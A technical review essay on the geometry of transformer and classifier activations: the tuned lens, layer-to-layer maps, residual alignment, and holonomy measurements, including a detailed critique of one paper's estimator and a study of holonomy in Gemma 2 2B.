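The logit lens, introduced in 2020, applies the flat rule across depth. It multiplies the residual stream at an earlier layer by a language model's final output matrix to see which next token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens works reasonably well in GPT-2 but poorly in several other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution over tokens differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

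The tuned lens inserts a learned affine map before the output matrix, replacing the activation h at layer l with A_l h + b_l. Belrose and colleagues kept the model fixed and trained each map to reproduce the final layer's predictions. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, this gave more accurate and less biased predictions than the logit lens. They also found that the directions that most influence the lens tend to strongly influence the model's own output. Useful maps from each layer to the last therefore exist, but each map is trained only to match predictions, so it need not preserve features that the output matrix ignores.

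A map between adjacent layers is easier to fit, so a high score is less informative. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (Jeong, Paeng and Suh, 2026) cites Razzhigaev and colleagues, who measured a Procrustes similarity of about 0.99 between adjacent transformer layers. But a residual layer adds an update to its input, so the identity map is already a good first guess. If the update is a third as long as the hidden state and perpendicular to it, the cosine between the old and new vectors is still 0.95. That update also turns the vector by 18 degrees, and five such turns in the same plane add up to more than a right angle. The same reservation applies to the high cosines that *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports between adjacent layers of LLaDA-8B on three arithmetic tasks, with and without instruction tuning.

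A more demanding test is to predict the update alone. Oskin (2026) did this in *Through the Looking Glass*, using a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small architecture. For each layer, he fitted one fixed linear map on some token positions and scored it on others. The maps accounted for a median of 74 percent of the update, and rotations alone for 63 percent, measured as the square root of the share of squared length. The more usual measure, the share of squared length itself, gives about 55 and 40 percent. The gap between the two kinds of map was more than three times as large in the first layer as in the rest, so the first layer reshapes the activations most.

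Oskin also replaced one layer's output with the map's prediction at the position being read. The model still chose the same token in a median of 92 percent of cases. But when the maps replaced all the components at that position, so that their errors could accumulate, the model chose the same token in only about a quarter of cases.

### Directions that persist across layers

Three further studies test whether successive layers act along the same directions. Li and Papyan (2024) examined image classifiers with residual connections in *Residual Alignment*. For each block, they computed the Jacobian J_i of the update the block adds to its input, excluding the skip connection. The leading singular vectors of J_i are the input directions that affect the update most and the output directions in which the update changes. In trained networks, these input and output directions lined up with each other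 and across blocks. A block therefore mainly stretches the activations along a few fixed directions without turning them.

The largest singular value also fell roughly as 1/i, where i counts blocks from the point at which alignment begins. That explains another of their findings, that the successive activations of one input lie at equal distances along a line. If block i stretches the leading direction by a factor of 1 + 1/i, the first n blocks together stretch it by

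2 × 3/2 × 4/3 × … × (n + 1)/n = n + 1,

so each block adds the same length. Li and Papyan prove a version of this for two classes, assuming that the linear approximations are exact.

The alignment appeared on five image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNette, and disappeared when the researchers removed the skip connections. However, they evaluated the Jacobians on training images and used strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that they say strengthens the effect. The fully connected networks were also weak, reaching only 58 percent test accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the convolutional ones reached 87 to 89 percent.

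Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, extended the measurement to more than 30 language models. Their coupling score is high if the leading singular vectors of one block's Jacobian nearly diagonalize another's. Untrained models showed no coupling across depth. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, coupling grew during training, most strongly between adjacent layers. A model's average coupling predicted its benchmark scores (R² of 0.8) better than its size or depth did. The models differ in many other ways, so this correlation does not show that coupling improves performance.

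The paths through these language models are much less straight than the term "alignment" may suggest. Aubry and colleagues scaled every update to length 1, then divided the number of updates by the distance from start to finish, so a straight path scores 1. Trained models averaged 4.25 and untrained ones 6.54. In a 32-layer model, updates all at right angles to each other, roughly as in a high-dimensional random walk, would score √32, or about 5.7. By this measure, training made the paths straighter, but they were still closer to a random walk than to a straight line.

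Jeong and colleagues examined the weights themselves to learn why neighboring layers come to share directions. They trained 16-layer residual networks on MNIST and compared the leading right singular vectors of adjacent weight matrices, which are the input directions each matrix amplifies most. With ReLU, the average absolute cosine between these vectors was 0.96. It was 0.26 without an activation function and 0.36 without skip connections. Random directions give about 0.05.

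Their explanation involves gauge freedom. In a linear network, one can change the axes at every hidden layer separately and compensate in the neighboring matrices, replacing T_l with M_l T_l M_(l−1)⁻¹, the same law by which transport matrices change with the gauge. The network still computes the same function, so the layers' axes can drift apart during training. A nonlinear activation function applied to each entry removes this freedom. With skip connections, one layer's axes can no longer rotate relative to the next layer's without changing the function. Jeong and colleagues confirmed this by rotating the axes of trained networks, which did no harm in the linear network but broke the one with ReLU.

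In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, they found that matrices tend to share directions on the side that faces the residual stream:

| Weight matrix | Role | Mean cosine between adjacent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Query | reads from the stream | 0.82 |
| Key | reads from the stream | 0.77 |
| Gate | reads from the stream | 0.80 |
| Up | reads from the stream | 0.61 |
| Value | reads from the stream | 0.13 |
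| Attention output | writes to the stream | 0.89 |
| Down | writes to the stream | 0.70 |

Chance level is 0.0125, so even the value matrices score above chance. Jeong and colleagues attribute the value matrices' low score to the lack of a nonlinearity acting directly on the values. When they added such a nonlinearity to a small transformer, the values' directions became more continuous. Four of five other models followed the same pattern, but in Gemma-3-12B the matrices that write to the residual stream had scattered output directions. Many of the training experiments used only one random seed.

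### Comparing direct and composed maps

Fitted maps between three layers can disagree even though depth has no curvature. Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be the activations of the same inputs at layers 1, 2 and 3, and let Q₁₂, Q₂₃ and Q₁₃ be the Procrustes maps between them. A cycle test compares the product Q₁₂Q₂₃ with the direct map Q₁₃. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) points out that agreement is necessary for a common set of coordinates but does not show that the coordinates mean anything. Maps that form a tree, such as the tuned lens's maps from each layer to the last, pass automatically because a tree has no cycles.

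The network's own functions always pass too, because the function from layer 1 to layer 3 is the composition of the two steps. By the chain rule, the same is true of their Jacobians. Only fitted maps can fail, and they can do so without any noise or nonlinearity. Suppose the activations at layer 1 have two uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance. The first step doubles the first coordinate, and the second step doubles lengths along the 45-degree diagonal. Neither step includes a rotation, but while Q₁₂ is the identity, Q₂₃ is a rotation by 11.3 degrees and Q₁₃ is a rotation by 6.3 degrees in the same direction. Going through layer 2 therefore rotates the activations 5 degrees more than going directly from layer 1 to layer 3. The two results differ because rotations cannot represent the stretching.

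Allowing any linear map fitted by least squares removes this error. The product of the two maps then agrees with the direct map unless layer 1 linearly predicts something about layer 3 that layer 2 does not. Disagreement would therefore show a limitation of linear prediction through layer 2, not curvature.

There seems to be no published cycle test between the layers of a single network. The closest is in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), which aligned separately trained models that represent images and text. On three image datasets, mapping through an intermediate model gave almost the same retrieval and classification performance as mapping directly, and occasionally better. A round trip between two models is a weaker test, since Procrustes maps fitted on the same data in opposite directions are exact inverses. The paper therefore fitted each direction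 on its own random 95 percent of the training pairs, but any two such subsets share at least 90 percent of all the pairs.

### A common space with drifting features

The main objection to treating depth as a base is that a residual network doesn't need a transport rule between its layers. The skip connection adds vectors entry by entry, so the architecture already uses the flat rule. The gauge argument of Jeong and colleagues strengthens this objection. A gauge theory would let each layer choose its axes independently, but the only rotation that remains in a transformer is a single one applied to the whole residual stream. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that this rotation leaves the function unchanged if every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream rotates with it. The flat rule also has some practical support.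 When *Beyond Adjacent Layers* compressed Qwen2.5-7B from 28 layers to 14, choosing which layers to group by plain cosine similarity worked better than choosing by CKA.

Even if the axes stay fixed, features may move relative to them, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. In Pythia 12B, two outlier dimensions dominated the covariance of the activations from layer 4 onward. After they removed these dimensions, the covariance matrices of two layers still became less alike the farther apart the layers were. A tuned-lens map trained for one layer usually worked well at nearby layers, and it lost more accuracy at layers whose covariances were less similar to that layer's (rank correlation −0.78).

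Oskin provides more direct evidence of drift. He compared the tokens that one component promotes with the tokens that a later component responds to. The correlation was −0.02 when he described the first component using the output matrix and the second using its own layer's average activations. It rose to +0.28 when he used the average activations from the second component's layer for both. The direction that represents a token in the middle of the network therefore differs from the one the output matrix uses. But he also found that between the first two layers and the last, the stream largely carries a written vector in its original coordinates. A vector written before the second layer kept only a tenth of its direction by the output, while one written in the last third of the network kept up to eight tenths.

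Drift is thus a good reason to fit maps between layers, especially near the input and output, but it does not make the residual stream a set of separate spaces. The objection applies only to residual networks. A plain network whose layers have different widths has no common space, so comparing its layers requires some map. In both kinds of network, a single fixed linear map per layer has the same Jacobian for every input, so with the flat rule between inputs, every depth-by-input square closes. In Oskin's model, such maps miss about 45 percent of the update's squared length. Any mismatch must come from this missed part, which also includes what attention brings in from other tokens.

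## Holonomy measured in image classifiers

Within a single layer, a loop of inputs can enclose an area, so a transport rule from input to input can have curvature. In *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy* (ICLR 2026), Vasileios Sevetlidis and George Pavlidis define such a rule and measure its holonomy in small image classifiers. The base is the space of images, the fiber over an image is the activation space of one chosen layer, and the transport rule is a rotation found by Procrustes alignment. They report that holonomy grows with the size of the loop, separates networks that look alike under CKA, and correlates with robustness. However, their printed algorithm aligns each set of activations with itself, which gives no rotation in any network, and most of their scores are about as large as rounding errors.

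### From a loop of images to a score

The estimator first needs a pool of activations, which comes from passing 2,048 images through the network. It whitens them, replacing each activation z with

z̃ = Σ^(−1/2)(z − μ),

where μ is the mean of the pool and Σ its covariance matrix. Afterward the pool has the same variance in every direction. The theory assumes this full whitening, but in the experiments Sevetlidis and Pavlidis only standardized each feature separately, which leaves correlations between features in place. They say that the two versions gave similar outcomes.

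To build a loop around a test image, they find the 512 training images closest to it in pixel values and take the plane of the two directions in which these vary most. Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius r in this plane form the loop. Each of its 12 edges then goes through the same steps:

1. Average the whitened activations at the two ends of the edge to get a midpoint m.
2. Find the k pool activations nearest to m, and subtract a weighted mean in which closer ones count more. The resulting matrix, with k rows, serves as the cloud X at one end of the edge and as the cloud Y at the other.
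3. Find the q directions in which the clouds vary most, and write them as the columns of a matrix B.
4. Use Procrustes alignment to find the q × q rotation R that best maps XB onto YB, excluding reflections.
5. Extend R to all p dimensions as BRBᵀ + (I − BBᵀ), which leaves the other directions unchanged.

The product of the 12 extended rotations is the holonomy H, and the score is

h = ‖H − I‖ / (2√p).

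The measure h ranges from 0, when H rotates nothing, to 1, when H reverses every vector. For small rotations, h is half the root mean square of H's p rotation angles.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis prove that the score and the rotation angles are gauge-invariant, meaning that rotating or reflecting the whitened activations does not change them. With full whitening, any invertible affine change of the original activations also leaves the score unchanged, because whitening turns the change into a rotation or reflection. They also prove that reversing the loop inverts H, that the score is zero for a network without nonlinearities, and that in a smooth network the score shrinks at least in proportion to the radius.

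### The reported scores

The first set of experiments used MNIST and a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, with k = 128 and q = 64. The second set used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-18, a convolutional network with residual connections. For ResNet-18, the activation was the average of each feature map over the image, and the settings for the layer2 stage were k = 192 and q = 96. Both sets used five random seeds.

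| Layer | Score at r = 0.10 | Slope of score against r | Slope × 0.10, as share of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, hidden layer 1 | 6.42 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.54 × 10⁻⁶ | 24% |
| MNIST, hidden layer 2 | 2.86 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.10 × 10⁻⁶ | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, layer1 | 6.01 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.52 × 10⁻⁷ | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, layer2 | 4.45 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.66 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.1% |

These rotations are very small. In the first MNIST layer, the typical angle is 1.3 millionths of a radian, or about a quarter of an arcsecond. For comparison, the arrow carried around a circle of radius 0.1 on the unit sphere turned by 0.031 radians.

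The last column, calculated from the other two, is the approximate share of the score that depends on the radius. If holonomy shrank to zero with the loop, as the theory requires, a straight-line fit would pass through the origin and this share would be 100 percent. Instead, the fits leave more than three quarters of each score at radius zero, and nearly all of it in layer2. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also fitted a line to the layer2 scores for the three smallest radii, 0.02 to 0.10. The slope was 1.44 × 10⁻⁷ (95 percent confidence interval −1.07 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.22 × 10⁻⁷). This interval includes zero, so the data do not show that the score grows with radius in this range, although the paper describes the result as near-linear.

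By the area law, a smooth connection gives quadratic growth, not linear growth. This is consistent with the theorem, which sets only an upper limit. Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, used a Jacobian-based transport rule in a language model and found that the angle grew as the radius to the power 2.03.

The evidence that holonomy grows with depth is mixed. The abstract of *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy* in the conference listing claims that holonomy scales with both radius and depth, while the version in the paper itself claims this only for radius. The second MNIST layer scored more than four times as high as the first, but on CIFAR-10 the deeper of the two layers scored lower. There is no clear trend with width either. As the MNIST network widened from 128 to 1,024 units, the slope went from 12.5 to 7.2, 9.9 and 6.3 millionths. The appendix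 describes these results as consistent though saturating growth.

### Aligning a cloud with itself

The main problem is in step 2. Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation R that minimizes ‖XBR − YB‖², but the algorithm sets X = Y, so the identity rotation already gives a perfect match. Any perfect match must leave every row of XB unchanged, and only the identity does this if the rows span all q dimensions. This argument is a reading of the printed method and not a published criticism, but it uses only the paper's formulas.

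The same conclusion follows from the matrix that the algorithm decomposes, M = (XB)ᵀ(YB). With X = Y this becomes

M = (XB)ᵀ(XB),

which is symmetric. For any vector v, vᵀMv = ‖XBv‖², which is never negative, so M is positive semidefinite. If XB has full rank, all of M's eigenvalues are positive. Writing M = QΛQᵀ, with Q orthogonal and Λ diagonal, gives a singular value decomposition in which the left and right singular vectors are the same, so the best rotation is QQᵀ = I. The main text also weights the rows by their closeness to m, but positive weights do not change the argument.

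For example, the cloud of three points (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, −1) in the plane gives an M with rows (8, 2) and (2, 2). The best angle φ maximizes (8 + 2) cos φ + (2 − 2) sin φ, where the coefficient of the sine is the difference between the off-diagonal entries. Because M is symmetric, the sine term vanishes and φ = 0 is best. Two different clouds would generally give unequal off-diagonal entries, and therefore a rotation.

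None of this depends on the network. The activations at the ends of an edge are used only to compute the midpoint m, which is used only to select the pool images that enter the cloud. Swapping the two ends leaves m unchanged, so the algorithm returns the same R in both directions. Transport along a reversed edge should be the inverse of R, and a small rotation equals its own inverse only if it is the identity.

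The theorems in the paper are consistent with this reading, since a method that always returned the identity would have all the listed properties. The proof that affine networks score zero derives R = I from X = Y, without using the assumption that the network is affine. In the proof for small radii, both clouds consist of the same pool activations minus the same center, so they are identical, although the proof describes them as differing slightly because the Jacobian changes along the edge.

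The actual program may differ from the printed algorithm. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis write that the algorithm's "steps and symbols match the code", and they promise to release the code with their configurations. However, no public repository seems to exist, and a third-party summary of *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy* lists the code as still to be confirmed. That leaves only the reported numbers to check against, and they may not settle the question.

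### Scores the size of rounding errors

If every rotation should be the identity, the scores must come from numerical error. Deep-learning software usually computes in single precision, where the numbers just above 1 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. If each entry of a 64 × 64 rotation matrix is off by that much, the error matrix has norm 7.7 × 10⁻⁶, and dividing by 2√512 gives a score of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ for one edge. Twelve independent errors of this size combine to about 5.9 × 10⁻⁷, compared with the reported 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the first MNIST layer. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of several, but rounding alone can clearly produce scores of about the reported size.

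The controls matter more than this estimate, because they measure the error directly. For several of them, the main text and the appendix of *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy* give different values:

| Measurement | Main text (× 10⁻⁷) | Appendix (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST hidden layer 1, r = 0.10 | 6.4 | 2.9–8.3, depending on settings |
| Network without nonlinearities | 0.096 | 3.3 |
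| MNIST hidden layer 1, r about 0.0001 | 0.42 | 2.0 |
| MNIST hidden layer 1, r from 0.001 to 0.02 | 2.4–2.5 | 2.4–2.5 |
| MNIST hidden layer 1, r = 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The trained network scores 67 times as high as the linear control according to the values in the main text, which would be good evidence of a real effect. But it scores only about twice as high according to the values in the appendix, and lower than the control under some settings. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

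The loop of radius zero scored higher than all five small loops, which is harder to reconcile with a real effect. This loop repeats one image at every point, so its correct score is exactly zero. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis accept that the scores at these radii are the numerical floor of their estimator and argue that the signal appears at larger radii. But on CIFAR-10 the layer2 scores at r = 0.10 are between 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.7 × 10⁻⁷, close to this floor, and they vary little with radius.

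Another check is to vary the number of points on the loop. A regular polygon with 24 corners encloses 1.5 percent more area than one with 16 corners on the same circle, so true holonomy should barely change. The reported score rose by 13 percent, from 4.15 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.70 × 10⁻⁷. Rounding errors could explain the rise, since they would accumulate as the number of matrix products grows.

Two of the ablations (runs that change one part of the method) also fit the self-alignment reading. When X = Y and the rank is full, the best match is already a rotation, so allowing reflections should make no difference. In the appendix table, the score is 6.42 × 10⁻⁷ with or without reflections, but the main text reports an average increase of 5.37 × 10⁻⁷. The third change, separate whitening for each neighborhood, lowers the score to 2.22 × 10⁻⁷ in the table, but the main text reports an increase.

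The other ablation gave each end of an edge its own nearest neighbors, so X and Y were no longer equal. The score rose to 0.222, more than 300,000 times the standard value. A completely random rotation of 64 of the 512 directions would score about √(2 × 64)/(2√512) = 0.25. Procrustes alignment requires each row of X to correspond to a row of Y, and two separate lists of neighbors do not provide that correspondence. The ablation therefore probably replaced a method that always finds no rotation with one that finds nearly arbitrary rotations. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis instead see the higher score as proof that shared neighbors are essential.

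Rounding errors could produce the narrow confidence intervals of the MNIST scores (±5.7 × 10⁻⁹ for the first layer) and the consistent differences between layers and training methods, although both seem to count against rounding. The size of the errors depends on p, q and the spread of the cloud in different directions, all of which can differ systematically between networks. A score averaged over many matrix entries can then be quite reproducible. This could also explain why a random change of basis altered the MNIST score by only about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸.

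The reversal test is harder to assess because its interpretation depends on how Sevetlidis and Pavlidis computed the reversed loop. Composing a loop with its inverse left a gap of 7.1 × 10⁻⁸ on MNIST, well below the score of a single loop. If they computed the reversed loop from scratch, rounding errors should not have canceled so well, and the result would be evidence that the rotation is real. If they transposed H to get the inverse, the test only confirms that H is nearly orthogonal.

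### The translation test

The best evidence for a real effect comes from an experiment in the appendix, in which Sevetlidis and Pavlidis moved an MNIST digit around a loop of four positions. They shifted it one pixel along one axis, one pixel along the other, then back along the first and back along the second. Pixels that left one side of the image reappeared on the opposite side. They compared two convolutional networks. One used circular padding and no pooling, so it treated all positions alike. The other padded the image with zeros and used max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, so its features changed irregularly as the digit moved.

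The first network scored 8.41 × 10⁻⁷ and the second 2.99 × 10⁻⁴, about 360 times as much. Ordinary rounding in a well-conditioned calculation does not produce the second score, so either the program aligned two different clouds, contrary to the printed algorithm, or the calculation was poorly conditioned.

The paper reports the norm ‖H − I‖ as well as the score, and their ratio implies that p was about 64, which is also the default value of q for MNIST. If this experiment used the default, step 3 kept every direction, including those in which the cloud hardly varies. If XB lacks full rank, M has zero eigenvalues, and the singular vectors for those directions are arbitrary. One missing direction is harmless because reflections are not allowed, which fixes its sign. The appendix includes such a case, with k = q = 96. Subtracting the center leaves at most 95 independent rows, and the score of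 6.74 × 10⁻⁷ is unremarkable. If two directions are missing, the result can contain any rotation in the plane they span.

An arbitrary rotation would usually be large, however. A random rotation in one plane scores about 0.125 when p = 64, hundreds of times more than the second network did. A nearly missing pair of directions fits better. If a small error matrix E disturbs M, the fitted rotation in the plane of two eigenvectors i and j has the angle

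(E_ij − E_ji) / (λ_i + λ_j),

approximately, where λ_i and λ_j are the eigenvalues. The largest rotation angle in the second network was 0.003 radians. With rounding errors of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ times the largest eigenvalue, this angle requires two eigenvalues that sum to about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the largest. Eigenvalues of M are squared spreads, so the cloud's spread in each of these two directions would be roughly half a percent of its greatest spread. Two channels that are almost inactive near the test image could cause that. Rotation in a single plane also accounts for more than half of the reported ‖H − I‖², and possibly all of it, as one would expect from one weak pair of directions.

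This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the paper gives no singular values for the clouds. Repeating the calculation in double precision would show whether it is correct, because that would shrink a rounding effect by a factor of several hundred million but leave a real rotation unchanged.

Even a real difference would be weak evidence about curvature in the first network. That network has circular padding, so shifting the image shifts its feature maps without otherwise changing them. If the experiment averaged each map over the image, as the standard procedure does, all four positions gave exactly the same activation. In that case, the loop had radius zero in activation space, and the network's score of 8.41 × 10⁻⁷ is another measurement of the numerical floor.

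### The comparison with CKA

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis claim that holonomy detects differences that CKA misses. To test this, they aligned activations from the first layer of an MNIST classifier with an orthogonal Procrustes map and obtained a CKA of 0.987, while the holonomy remained above zero. They conclude that nearly identical representations can have different geometry along paths.

Showing that holonomy differs between networks that CKA rates as similar would require two networks with high mutual CKA whose holonomies differ by more than the numerical floor. The comparison doesn't report such a pair of scores. It reports a nonzero holonomy score alongside a high CKA, and every network would pass that test because the floor is itself above zero. The alignment step is also unnecessary, because rotations don't change CKA.

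The reported misfit after alignment, 2.19 × 10⁻⁸, is also puzzling. If both matrices had unit size, one would be an almost exact rotation of the other, and CKA would be 1 to many decimal places, so the misfit must be on some other scale.

### The link to robustness

The claim about robustness rests on four ways of training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The first was ordinary training. The second, label smoothing, sets the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1. The third, mixup, trains on blends of two images and their labels. The fourth, adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD), trains on images altered in several small steps to mislead the network. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis then tested accuracy on clean images, on images with blur, color changes or noise, and on images altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack.

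| Training | Holonomy (× 10⁻⁷) | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.46 | 82.37% | 36.54% | 57.11% |
| Label smoothing | 3.04 | 81.32% | 34.81% | 58.27% |
| Mixup | 3.19 | 74.11% | 22.51% | 49.54% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 4.74 | 12.24% | 67.85% | 11.96% |

Across the four averages, holonomy has a correlation of 0.94 with FGSM accuracy and −0.96 with both clean accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images. These correlations are almost entirely due to the adversarially trained network. Without it, the correlations in the table become 0.27 for FGSM accuracy, 0.28 for clean accuracy and 0.04 for accuracy on corrupted images. Three points are too few to establish a relationship in either direction, as are four when one is so far from the rest.

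That network, which has the highest holonomy in the table, also failed as a classifier. It reached 12 percent accuracy on clean images, and guessing among the ten classes would give 10 percent. Its accuracy under attack was more than five times higher, although attacks are meant to lower accuracy. This is not robustness in the usual sense. It can happen if the altered pixels give away the correct label or if the evaluation contains an error.

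Counting each seed separately gives 20 data points. Holonomy's correlation with accuracy is 0.81 under both FGSM and a ten-step PGD attack, but the rank correlations, which an extreme group affects less, are 0.57 and 0.50. After controlling for clean accuracy, the partial correlations are 0.22 for FGSM, 0.28 for PGD and 0.03 for corrupted images. The p-values for holonomy in the matching regressions are 0.36, 0.25 and 0.91. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis acknowledge that the additional signal is modest, but with these p-values the data are also compatible with no additional signal.

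They also recommend measuring holonomy early in training to choose between runs, because it already correlates with eventual robustness. The evidence linking holonomy to robustness at the end of training is too weak to support this use. If the scores reflect rounding error, they could still correlate with accuracy, because training methods change how evenly activations spread over directions, and this spread affects rounding error. The score would then be an indirect and rather fragile measure of the spread, which one can compute directly from the singular values.

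### What a working estimator would need

The clouds at the two ends of an edge must differ in a way that reflects the network, and their rows must still correspond. One option is to apply the same k small changes to both images. Row j of X is the activation for the first image with change j, and row j of Y is the activation for the second image with the same change. In an affine network the two centered clouds are equal, so the score is zero because the network is affine and not because of how the method builds the clouds. In other networks the clouds reflect the Jacobians at the two images, which generally differ. However, the same k changes are used around the whole loop, so exact rotations between clouds cancel and only differences in stretching can produce holonomy.

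Transport can also be computed without paired rows, using the directions in which small changes of the input move the activation. At each of the 12 loop points, an orthonormal basis for these directions forms the columns of B_i, and the rotation closest to B_(i+1)ᵀB_i carries coordinates from point i to point i+1. This applies the pendulum's projection rule to the network's tangent planes and measures how the network bends a surface of inputs.

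In both designs, the clouds must be smaller than the loop. The MNIST experiments used the nearest 128 of 2,048 pool images, which would be more than half of the pool's images of one digit if the ten classes are roughly equal in size. Moving the midpoint slightly hardly changes such a neighborhood, so even a correct alignment rule would show little change along a small loop. Using small changes to the images themselves, or the Jacobian, avoids this problem.

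A holonomy measurement should be tested on a case with a known answer before it is used on a trained network. For the projection rule, that case can be a function that maps a plane of inputs onto a unit sphere. A loop of 12 points around a circle of radius 0.1 on the sphere should turn a tangent vector by about 0.030 radians, slightly less than the full circle would. Halving the radius should reduce the turn to a quarter of that. The printed algorithm would return zero for both loops, apart from rounding, provided its clouds have full rank.

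## Holonomy measured in Gemma 2 2B

In July 2026, Richards, an independent researcher, measured holonomy in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model with open weights, using the projection rule on the network's own tangent planes. Richards tested whether holonomy is concentrated in meaningful directions, and wrote down the prediction, sample size and analysis before inspecting the measurements. Contrary to the prediction, loops in planes spanned by two active features had about 26 percent less holonomy than loops in planes with one active and one inactive feature. The cause of this difference is still unknown. Javidnia (2026) had already measured holonomy in another language model, Llama 3.2 3B, in March. Richards's measurements follow the area law, unlike those in image classifiers.

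### Planes built from features

The study concerns the residual stream after layer 12, where each activation has 2,304 entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild such activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions SAE features, and many seem to correspond to recognizable properties of the text. A feature is active when its coefficient in the sum is positive. Richards used a publicly available SAE with about 16,000 features, of which about 82 are active at a time.

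The earlier loops in image classifiers lay in planes of greatest variation among similar images, which, as *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy* acknowledges, may not align with meaningful directions. Richards compared three types of plane through each activation:

- An active-feature plane contains the directions of two active features, chosen as the strongest usable pair.
- A mixed-feature plane contains one active feature and one inactive feature picked at random.
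- A random plane contains two random directions.

The main prediction was that active-feature planes would have at least 25 percent more holonomy than mixed ones. Richards also predicted that holonomy would rise from random to mixed to active planes, and that it would rise with the activation's magnitude within the plane.

### Transport with the restricted Jacobian

Let f be the map from the last token's activation at layer 12 to its output at layer 13, with all earlier tokens held fixed. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the directions d₁ and d₂ that span the plane. A small loop in this plane passes through points around a center. At each point i, Richards computed JD_i, the product of the Jacobian of f at that point and D. Its columns are the images of d₁ and d₂ at layer 13, and they span the tangent plane of the surface onto which f maps the original plane.

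Transport from one loop point to the next is the 2 × 2 matrix

S_i = (JD_(i+1))⁺ JD_i,

where the plus sign denotes the pseudoinverse. A pair of coefficients a describes the vector a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ in the plane. Multiplying by JD_i gives the corresponding vector at layer 13. The pseudoinverse projects that vector perpendicularly onto the next tangent plane and returns its coefficients there. The product of all the S_i around the loop is the holonomy H, and Richards divided the absolute value of its rotation angle by the enclosed area. This area is measured with the pullback metric on the plane, M = (JD)ᵀ(JD), the same construction that layer theory uses to carry lengths backward through a network.

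Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, used almost the same rule on the surfaces formed by the images a generative network can produce. After each projection, they rescaled the vector to its original length, a step Richards's rule omits. Without it, the vector shrinks slightly as it goes around the loop. For example, it loses about 0.8 percent of its length on a 12-point loop of radius 0.1 on a unit sphere. Using more steps reduces this shrinkage. Using a smaller loop does too, but it reduces how far the vector turns by the same factor.

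After the main experiment, Richards varied the radius of a small subset of loops and found that the angle grew as the radius to the power 2.03, close to the area law. Constant rounding errors would give a power near 0, so the angles in this subset reflect something real about the network.

### The curvature of a surface at layer 13

The plane at layer 12 is flat. The measured curvature belongs to its image under f, a two-dimensional surface in the activation space of layer 13, and the angle per unit of area is that surface's intrinsic curvature K. A standard formula due to Gauss expresses it through second derivatives. Let n₁₁, n₁₂ and n₂₂ be the second derivatives of f in the directions d₁ and d₂, keeping only the parts perpendicular to the surface. Then

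K = (n₁₁ · n₂₂ − ‖n₁₂‖²) / det M.

If f were affine, all three would be zero, and so would K. But K can also be zero when f is strongly nonlinear. The surface (x, y, x²/2) is bent like a gutter and has K = 0, because only n₁₁ differs from zero. A low value of Richards's main score therefore does not necessarily mean that the layer is almost linear on the plane. The score also ignores the sign of K. At the origin, the saddle (x, y, xy) has K = −1 and the bowl (x, y, x²/2 + y²/2) has K = 1, so the score does not distinguish them, although the two directions interact only in the saddle.

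This curvature also exists only because transport is restricted to two directions. If the layer is invertible, the pullback metric on all 2,304 dimensions is flat, so a vector carried with the full Jacobian returns unchanged. The same is true of any invertible network of constant width. A vector carried around Richards's loops rotates because it has to stay in a tangent plane, as does the swing direction of Foucault's pendulum.

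So K depends on the plane, the map f, and how one measures length at layer 13, not on the layer-12 activation space alone. If we double every output of the layer, the angles stay the same but the areas quadruple, so K falls to a quarter. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (2026) notes that giving the output directions different weights is equivalent to adding a fixed linear map after the network. Such a map can change K by different factors in different planes, much as stretching a sphere into an ellipsoid raises its curvature in some places and lowers it in others. Richards used Euclidean length at layer 13. Measuring the output at layer 20, or in the final token probabilities, could change how the same planes rank.

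### Design and results

Richards recorded the activation at the 64th token of each of 390 Wikipedia articles and used these activations as base points. At each base point, Richards drew a loop at two magnitudes in each of three planes, for a total of 2,340 measurements.

A strong activation has a larger component in a plane of its own active features than in other planes, so Richards set the component to a fixed length. Richards measured it with the pullback metric, rescaled it to 32.28 or 45.00, left the rest of the activation unchanged, and drew the loop around the resulting point. The components in random planes were too small to share a range with those in the other two types of plane, so Richards left the three-way ordering undefined, as the written plan required.

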